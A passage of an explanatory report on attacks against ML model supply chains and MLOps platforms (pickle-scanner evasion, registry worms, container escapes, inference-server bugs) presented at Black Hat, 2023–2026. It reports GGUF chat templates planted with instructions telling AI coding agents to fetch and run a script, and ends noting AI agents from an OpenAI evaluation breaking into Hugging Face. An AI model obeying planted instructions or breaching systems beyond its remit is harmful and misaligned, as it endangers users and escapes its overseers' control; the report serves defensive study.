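### Ravia's case for running the model

Itay Ravia, head of research at Aim Security, also spoke at Black Hat USA on 6 August 2025. He argued that inspecting files without running them could never work well enough. In his written account, Ravia (2025), in *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed*, he described several kinds of failure:

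- Lists of dangerous functions are incomplete. Ravia had an AI agent search popular Python packages for functions that wrap dangerous ones, and it quickly found dozens that scanners did not list.
- Some files carry code of their own as well as the names of library functions, and a scanner that reads only the names will miss what the code does.
- Scanners often imitate the pickle machine imperfectly. A file can exploit the difference so that the scanner records one function and Python imports another.
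- Some formats mix pickle instructions with raw numerical data, and a scanner may stop reading when it reaches the numbers.

Ravia was no more hopeful about lists of approved functions. The popular YOLO image-recognition models, for example, import their maker's package, and some also use a general Python function that is useful to attackers. A strict list would reject these models, but allowing that function would weaken the list for everyone.

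He supported his argument by claiming that static code analysis is NP-hard because it generalizes the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. The halting problem is in fact undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. But this rules out only a perfect scanner. A scanner can reject any file it cannot fully analyze, although it will then reject some harmless models, and its practicality depends on how many of those users are willing to lose.

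Ravia's alternative was a dynamic scanner, which loads the model in a sandbox, gives it input and records what it does. Loading a model mostly involves reading a file, so a model that starts another program or contacts a server stands out, whichever function it uses to do so. The method also works on formats that are hard to read, because the scanner can use the format's normal loading function.

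The argument is persuasive for code that acts immediately but weaker for code that waits. Trail of Bits' earlier Sleepy Pickle ran or stayed inactive depending on the computer's time zone. Aim was seeking a patent on its scanner. Ravia describes successful detections but gives no detection rate or count of false alarms.

### Google's reply, and repairs to Picklescan

George Litvinov and Andrew Johnston, security engineers at Google, described five new ways to get malicious pickles past Fickling, Picklescan and ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. They then introduced SaferPickle, an open-source library that checks a pickle just before a program loads it.

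According to GitHub's *SaferPickle*, the library loads the file with fake objects in place of the real ones, which quickly reveals many suspicious requests without carrying them out. For harder cases, it compares the file's instructions with lists of unsafe, suspicious and safe text. One line of code adds the check to every ordinary pickle load in a program, and an unsafe file produces an error. Litvinov and Johnston said Google used it to protect its own machine learning work and had made it the first pickle scanner in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security tools. Neither the talk's abstract nor the library's documentation gives a detection rate. SaferPickle checks files at the most important moment, when a program loads them, but it relies partly on lists, so its quality depends on how well someone maintains them.

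Picklescan has needed repeated fixes. In a 2026 presentation, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, included a timeline of Picklescan's failures that lists four ways around the scanner found by the software company Sonatype in March 2025 and three more found by JFrog that December. JFrog thanked Picklescan's creator for promptly fixing the three it found. Each fix helps only against a technique that somebody has already reported.

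Hugging Face has also added other companies' scanners, which improve detection only if they catch threats that the others miss. It added Protect AI's in October 2024, JFrog's in March 2025 and VirusTotal in October 2025, alongside Picklescan and the antivirus program ClamAV.

### How well the scanners do now

Liu, Peng Zhou and their colleagues published the most thorough test of that question at USENIX Security in August 2026. They tested Picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of Picklescan and Protect AI's online scanner. They identified 22 ways in which five machine learning frameworks store pickle data, including archives inside other archives, and put an easily recognizable malicious pickle in each to see whether the scanners could find it at all. All four scanners missed 19. The researchers also found nine kinds of malformed file that could make a scanner stop with an error,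 and seven of them got past every scanner.

They then looked for library functions that could do harm but weren't on a list of dangerous functions. A program traced how data moved through Python's standard library and three common packages, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote code to exploit the candidate functions it found. With some manual work, this produced 133 usable functions. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of them, and the other scanners missed nearly all.

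The researchers deliberately looked for functions that scanners would overlook, so 89% is not the rate at which scanners miss real malicious models. The results do show that new gaps have become easy to find. The language model produced 108 attacks that passed an automatic check, and 104 of them worked when the researchers tested them by hand. Protect AI has since updated its scanner with the findings and paid the researchers $12,000.

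Not every vendor could fix what the team reported. Keras's developers closed one attack route in version 3.9. NVIDIA fixed one problem in NeMo but put off fixing another for a year, saying it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". Picklescan's maintainers were still working on their fix when the paper appeared.

Pradhan and colleagues compared static scanning with the alternatives in July 2026. They made 3,000 malicious models using three new techniques and added 3,000 popular models that they assumed were safe.

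| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Safe models flagged, of 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picklescan | Static scanner | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static scanner | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | Restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 2,681 | 0 |

The result from ModelTracer, a different dynamic scanner, supports Ravia's argument. ModelTracer missed about 11% of the malicious models, and the researchers warn that code can detect an artificial environment and stay inactive. Running millions of models also takes far more computing power than reading them.

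Weights-only loading blocked all 2,000 models that used two of the techniques, but almost none that used the third, in which the victim first installs a Python package that replaces an approved component with the attacker's version. Someone who installs an attacker's package is already in serious trouble, so this failure is only weak evidence against the loader. But the instruction to install a package might not look odd, because some genuine model repositories list packages to install.

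Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, whose version of Picklescan flagged two of the three techniques. JFrog's scanner, Protect AI's scanner, ClamAV and VirusTotal flagged none. It is unclear whether SaferPickle was active in the VirusTotal check.

Fickling flagged 94% of the safe models when Pradhan and colleagues tested it, which seems to make it useless in practice. They probably tested its general analysis, not the mode that permits only functions Trail of Bits staff have reviewed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that this mode caught every malicious file in the company's test and passed 99% of the safe ones. The company made the malicious files itself by adding code to clean ones.

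Even a 1% error rate matters on a large hub. If one model in 8,000 were malicious, roughly the rate in the larger of the two searches, a scanner with those results would raise about 80 false alarms for every real attack. A company checking a few dozen models could review them all by hand, but Hugging Face, with millions, could not.

Liu and colleagues looked for their own techniques in the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found none. Four models used functions that were on neither of Hugging Face's lists, and Hugging Face had marked a fifth as unsafe, but none of the five showed any sign of malicious behaviour. Peng Zhou's proposal to warn about every unlisted function would therefore have produced at least four more false alarms. That seems acceptable if someone reviews the functions promptly, but users who see too many warnings about harmless files will learn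 to ignore them.

### Moving away from pickle

Safetensors files contain no instructions for a scanner to inspect, but not everyone has adopted the format. Academic researchers found in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper proposing another scanner, argues that people keep choosing pickle because it is convenient and flexible. Old files also remain in use long after better formats appear, and PyTorch can still open a type of archive it stopped producing years ago.

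Ravia pointed out that Transformers can load the code for an unusual architecture from the model's repository even when the weights are in safetensors, as it does for the popular Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2. Users must explicitly allow this, but Cherny found that NeMo had enabled it automatically. NVIDIA disclosed that flaw as CVE-2025-33236 in February 2026. Unit 42 found further flaws in libraries from NVIDIA, Apple and Salesforce, where malicious metadata in a model file could cause code to run.

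Attackers have begun to use other formats too. In November 2026, the security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the attackers altered the chat template, a short script in the file that prepares each prompt. Two of the models carried a hidden Windows remote-control program and began every reply with a command to unpack and run it. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

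Unlike many of the early pickle uploads, these models carried or fetched working malware. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, but a download did not necessarily infect anyone. The command in the first two models does nothing until a person or an AI agent runs it, and the attacker had added it only on 26 November.

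## Attacks on the platforms that store, train and serve models, 2023 to 2026

Wood broke into companies through their training pipelines, and other Black Hat speakers studied the platforms that run such pipelines. An MLOps platform typically has some or all of these parts:

- A notebook is a web page where a data scientist writes code in blocks, runs each block and sees its output underneath. JupyterLab is a popular example.
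- A pipeline, like those Wood attacked, can retrain a model whenever its data changes and put the new version into use if it passes its tests.
- A model registry stores finished models and their earlier versions, so that people and programs can request the latest one by name.
- A serving system, or inference server, loads a model and answers queries from other programs.

One malicious model can reach several of these parts because each may use the same file for a different purpose. A data scientist may try it in a notebook, a pipeline may train it further, and a serving system may load it to answer customers. The parts also store one another's passwords, so an intruder who starts in a notebook may find the key to the registry there. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how a single configuration mistake on a unified platform can expose credentials and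 cause severe financial losses.

Nitesh Surana spoke about Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning at Black Hat USA in 2023. According to IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, his research concerned resources attached to a workspace, such as file shares and cloud storage. IBM's researchers later attacked the same platform through a compromised user account. They used the platform's web page and programming interfaces to poison training data and copy out data and models, so an attacker with the right person's account may not need a software flaw.

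Peng Zhou, who had built the self-spreading models, also examined Azure's MLOps tools. In the abstract of his talk on them, Zhou (2025) reported that similar oversights recurred as the maintainers fixed the flaws he had disclosed, leaving several fixes incomplete.

### "From MLOps to MLOops", 2024

Shachar Menashe, who leads JFrog's security research, gave a broader account at Black Hat USA in August 2024. His team had examined six of the most popular open-source platforms to see how an attacker could misuse each feature. The written version, JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), draws examples from MLflow, Seldon Core, KServe, Metaflow and others. JFrog reported more than 20 CVEs in total, and Menashe's slides list 20 in 13 software components.

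Menashe distinguished between inherent weaknesses, which follow from a feature's purpose or the file formats it uses, and implementation flaws, which are coding mistakes that developers can patch.

The clearest inherent weakness is that some model formats run code when loaded. Serving systems load the models their users upload, so anyone allowed to upload a model can run code on the server, and no patch will change that as long as the platform accepts those formats. JFrog found inherent weaknesses more frightening because they have no CVEs or patches, so people either know about them or don't. Menashe said in his abstract, reprinted in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, that attackers could use them to infect an entire organization even when its platforms were fully patched.

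The distinction is useful but less firm than it sounds. Hugging Face's Datasets library used to run a Python script from a dataset's repository by default when someone loaded the dataset. JFrog classed this as inherent, but Hugging Face removed most of the danger in version 2.20.0, much as a patch would have, by requiring users to explicitly allow such scripts.

Developers also disagree about whether a weakness is a flaw. Ray, which spreads machine learning work across many computers, let anyone who could reach it over the network submit jobs without logging in. Its maintainers disputed the resulting CVE because their documentation told users to run Ray only in a strictly controlled network. JFrog called this unreasonable and cited research by Oligo Security, which had found that attackers were exploiting the weakness on thousands of servers. Similarly, in the default configurations of Seldon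 Core, MLRun and Metaflow, anyone on the network could run code by creating a pipeline.

### A settings file that could run code

The MLflow flaw CVE-2024-27132 allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker puts a script into a web page. The attacker could hide the script in a recipe, a text file of settings for a pipeline. The recipe format is safe in itself because it cannot hold instructions for Python to run, but MLflow's client library copied text from the recipe into its output without filtering it. The script runs in the victim's browser, where it can usually do only limited damage.

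A script in a block's output could do much more in a Jupyter notebook, which is designed to run Python and doesn't isolate output from the rest of the page. The script could create a new block of Python and run it on the computer hosting the notebook. An attacker could deliver the script by publishing a malicious recipe or altering a genuine one as it crossed an insecure network.

Filtering the output fixes the flaw in MLflow, but Jupyter's behaviour remains, so any other library with the same flaw would be just as dangerous. JFrog therefore recommended treating every cross-site scripting flaw in a machine learning library as a possible way to run code. It also released XSSGuard, a JupyterLab extension that isolates the risky parts of a notebook's output.

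### From one data scientist to a whole company

Menashe also demonstrated what he called an "ML worm", which combined a model registry, a flaw that raised the attacker's privileges remotely, and a data scientist who used the registry. In the longer version described in JFrog's written account, a data scientist first loads a malicious model from a public hub. Code in the model then looks for a way into the company's registry, which may have no login, may accept a password stored on the data scientist's computer, or may contain a flaw. The attacker then adds code to the models already in the registry. Colleagues and servers run that code when they request the latest versions as part of their normal work.

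JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* describes two flaws that could have served as the middle step. In Weave, a tool made by Weights & Biases, a user with few privileges could read restricted files, including one containing access keys. If an administrator's key was among them, the user could take over the server and alter the models in its registry. Weave version 0.50.8 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-7340. In ZenML's cloud service, someone with permission only to view another customer's server could become its administrator. ZenML fixed this flaw promptly, and it received no CVE because it was in a cloud service.

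The Weave attacker needed an account, and the worm could spread only through models in a format that runs code. If a company kept only safetensors files and its software refused everything else, an attacker who controlled the registry could still poison the models but could not spread the worm. Companies may underestimate how much the format of their internal models matters, because people tend to trust their own registry.

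JFrog also compared how two serving systems, KServe and Seldon Core, limit the damage from a malicious model. Both load models in containers, which are meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. KServe isolated models well, so code in one could not reach another without a further flaw, such as one in the operating system. Seldon Core kept all its models in the same container, so one malicious model could change other models' answers or send copies of those models to the attacker.

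Menashe expected many more such flaws because the platforms were young and AI experts are usually not security experts. In two years MLflow had 38 CVEs rated high or critical, while Jenkins, an older tool for automating software development, had 11. But CVE counts also depend on how many people look for flaws, and MLflow was getting a lot of attention from researchers, including JFrog's.

JFrog advised organizations to turn off features they do not use, require a login, and run pipelines and served models in separate containers. It also advised them to prefer formats such as safetensors and to scan models in any other format, for example with Picklescan. Scanning is the weakest of these recommendations, given the later tests of Picklescan. Requiring a login is probably the most valuable for a platform that has none, because without one an attacker on the network doesn't need a malicious model.

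### When strangers share the server

Companies that run models for the public have a harder problem, because their customers don't know one another and any of them may upload code. At Black Hat USA in August 2024, Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the cloud security company Wiz described attacks on three such providers, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They ran a malicious model as an ordinary customer, then looked for a way out of the environment the provider had given them.

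On Hugging Face, Wiz researchers added code to a private copy of GPT-2 and ran it on a service that lets people try models in a browser. Hugging Face's scanner labelled dangerous pickle files, but the service ran them anyway. The code ran in a container on a shared cluster. A common default setting let it take on the identity of the machine hosting the container, which the researchers used to obtain passwords that could have given them access to other customers' models.

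Wiz also found a problem in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. The system that built these applications stored them in an internal registry, and Wiz's code could overwrite everything in it. An attacker could have replaced other customers' applications with altered copies.

Replicate's customers upload a model together with the software needed to run it, so each upload is a program by design. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the researchers' container shared a neighbouring container's network connection, which was already logged in to a queue of customers' requests. They could interfere with that connection to read a request and change the model's answer, which they tested on another account of their own. An attacker could have read other customers' prompts, which may contain personal information, and sent those customers false answers without altering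 any model.

TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes Ben-Sasson as saying, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". Wiz's written accounts of Hugging Face and Replicate are more cautious, mostly describing what an attacker could have reached, and Wiz said that no Replicate customer's data was compromised. The researchers did, however, get past the barriers on all three services.

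All three providers fixed the problems. Replicate had done so soon after Wiz's report in January 2024. Hugging Face said it had resolved every issue related to the attack and had separated and strengthened the areas where it runs models. It also began using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It considered banning pickle but kept accepting it, with scans and warnings, because so many people still used it. This meant its servers still had to run pickle files, which it advised customers not to use in production.

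Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, told TechTarget that containers were not a secure enough barrier between customers. CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, supports his view because it let a malicious container take over the whole machine. The toolkit gives programs in containers access to graphics processors, and many cloud providers depend on it. Wiz returned to Black Hat USA in 2025 with a sequel, Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, which listed the toolkit among the company's targets.

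### Data that breaks the program reading it

Banning model formats that run code would still have left some attacks possible, as Patrick Ventuzelo and Nabih Benazzouz of the security company FuzzingLabs explained at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. They had prepared for Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for attacks on specified products and had just added an AI software category. One of their targets was Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer. It reads GGUF files, which hold a model's weights and descriptive fields.

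Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, described feeding Ollama large numbers of malformed model files to see what would fail. One part of the program accepted a descriptive field that was too long and passed it to a second part, which copied the text into a fixed-size space without its own length check. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes make a program run code, even though the file contains only text and numbers.

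The two researchers had only an "almost functional" attack when Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite, two weeks before the contest. The talk therefore shows that a data-only file could corrupt Ollama's memory, and it makes code execution look likely but does not prove it. Cherny's later finding about PyTorch tensors has a similar cause. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at another conference, explains that a program eventually uses the sizes and positions in a model file to determine how much memory to reserve and where to write. These values can each be valid but unsafe in combination.

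Data-only formats are still much safer than pickle, because an attack through them needs a bug, which developers can fix. But a company that has switched to them still has to keep its serving software up to date.

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz successfully attacked Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, through the model's name. Triton inserted the name into a system command without checking it, so someone who could send a request to load a model could add their own commands. NVIDIA released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

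NVIDIA already knew about the flaw FuzzingLabs used in the contest, as well as those used in three other entries against Triton. The company had assigned four engineers to audit its two products before the event, and they found more than 20 bugs. Of the ten attempts in the AI category, four succeeded with new flaws, four used flaws the vendor already knew about and two failed. Contests like this one evidently improve security before they begin, but they also suggest that the software had received little scrutiny until then.

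### The 2026 programmes

Models and the systems that run them remained on Black Hat's programme in 2026. Black Hat (2026) highlighted AI threats and supply chain weaknesses when it announced its April event in Singapore. TechIntelPro's *Black Hat Asia 2026 Unveils Key Insights on AI Security* (2026) lists attacks on AI models among the subjects of the event's 48 Briefings. Besides the TorchScript talk, the event included research by Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security on inference servers. Red Alpha's *Beyond Black Hat Asia*, an invitation to a follow-up session, describes flaws in the message queues that parts of these servers use to communicate, which could let attackers run code on many different servers.

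At Black Hat USA in August 2026, much of the attention had moved to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code or sending messages. Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, counted 35 talks on AI among 121 Briefings and found that most of the research on attacking AI concerned agents. Rousseau wrote for Straiker, an AI security company, and worked from the programme before the event. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), which compared Black Hat and two neighbouring conferences, found that talks combining AI with attack techniques rose from 23 in 2025 to 47 in 2026, while those on AI and defence fell from 19 to 17. Neither count covers Black Hat's events in Asia or Europe.

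Some of the agent talks were also about supply chains. Researchers from the company Zenity presented a system for testing the instruction files and external tools that people download for their agents, either of which may be malicious. As with a model from a hub, the question is who made the file or tool and what it will do when someone uses it.

Older weaknesses also persisted. Lumelsky and his colleague Gal Elbaz described a criminal campaign that took over Ray clusters and used them to find and infect others, two years after Menashe had criticized Ray for its missing login. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI researchers discussed the incident at Black Hat USA. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported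 no evidence of tampering with its public models.
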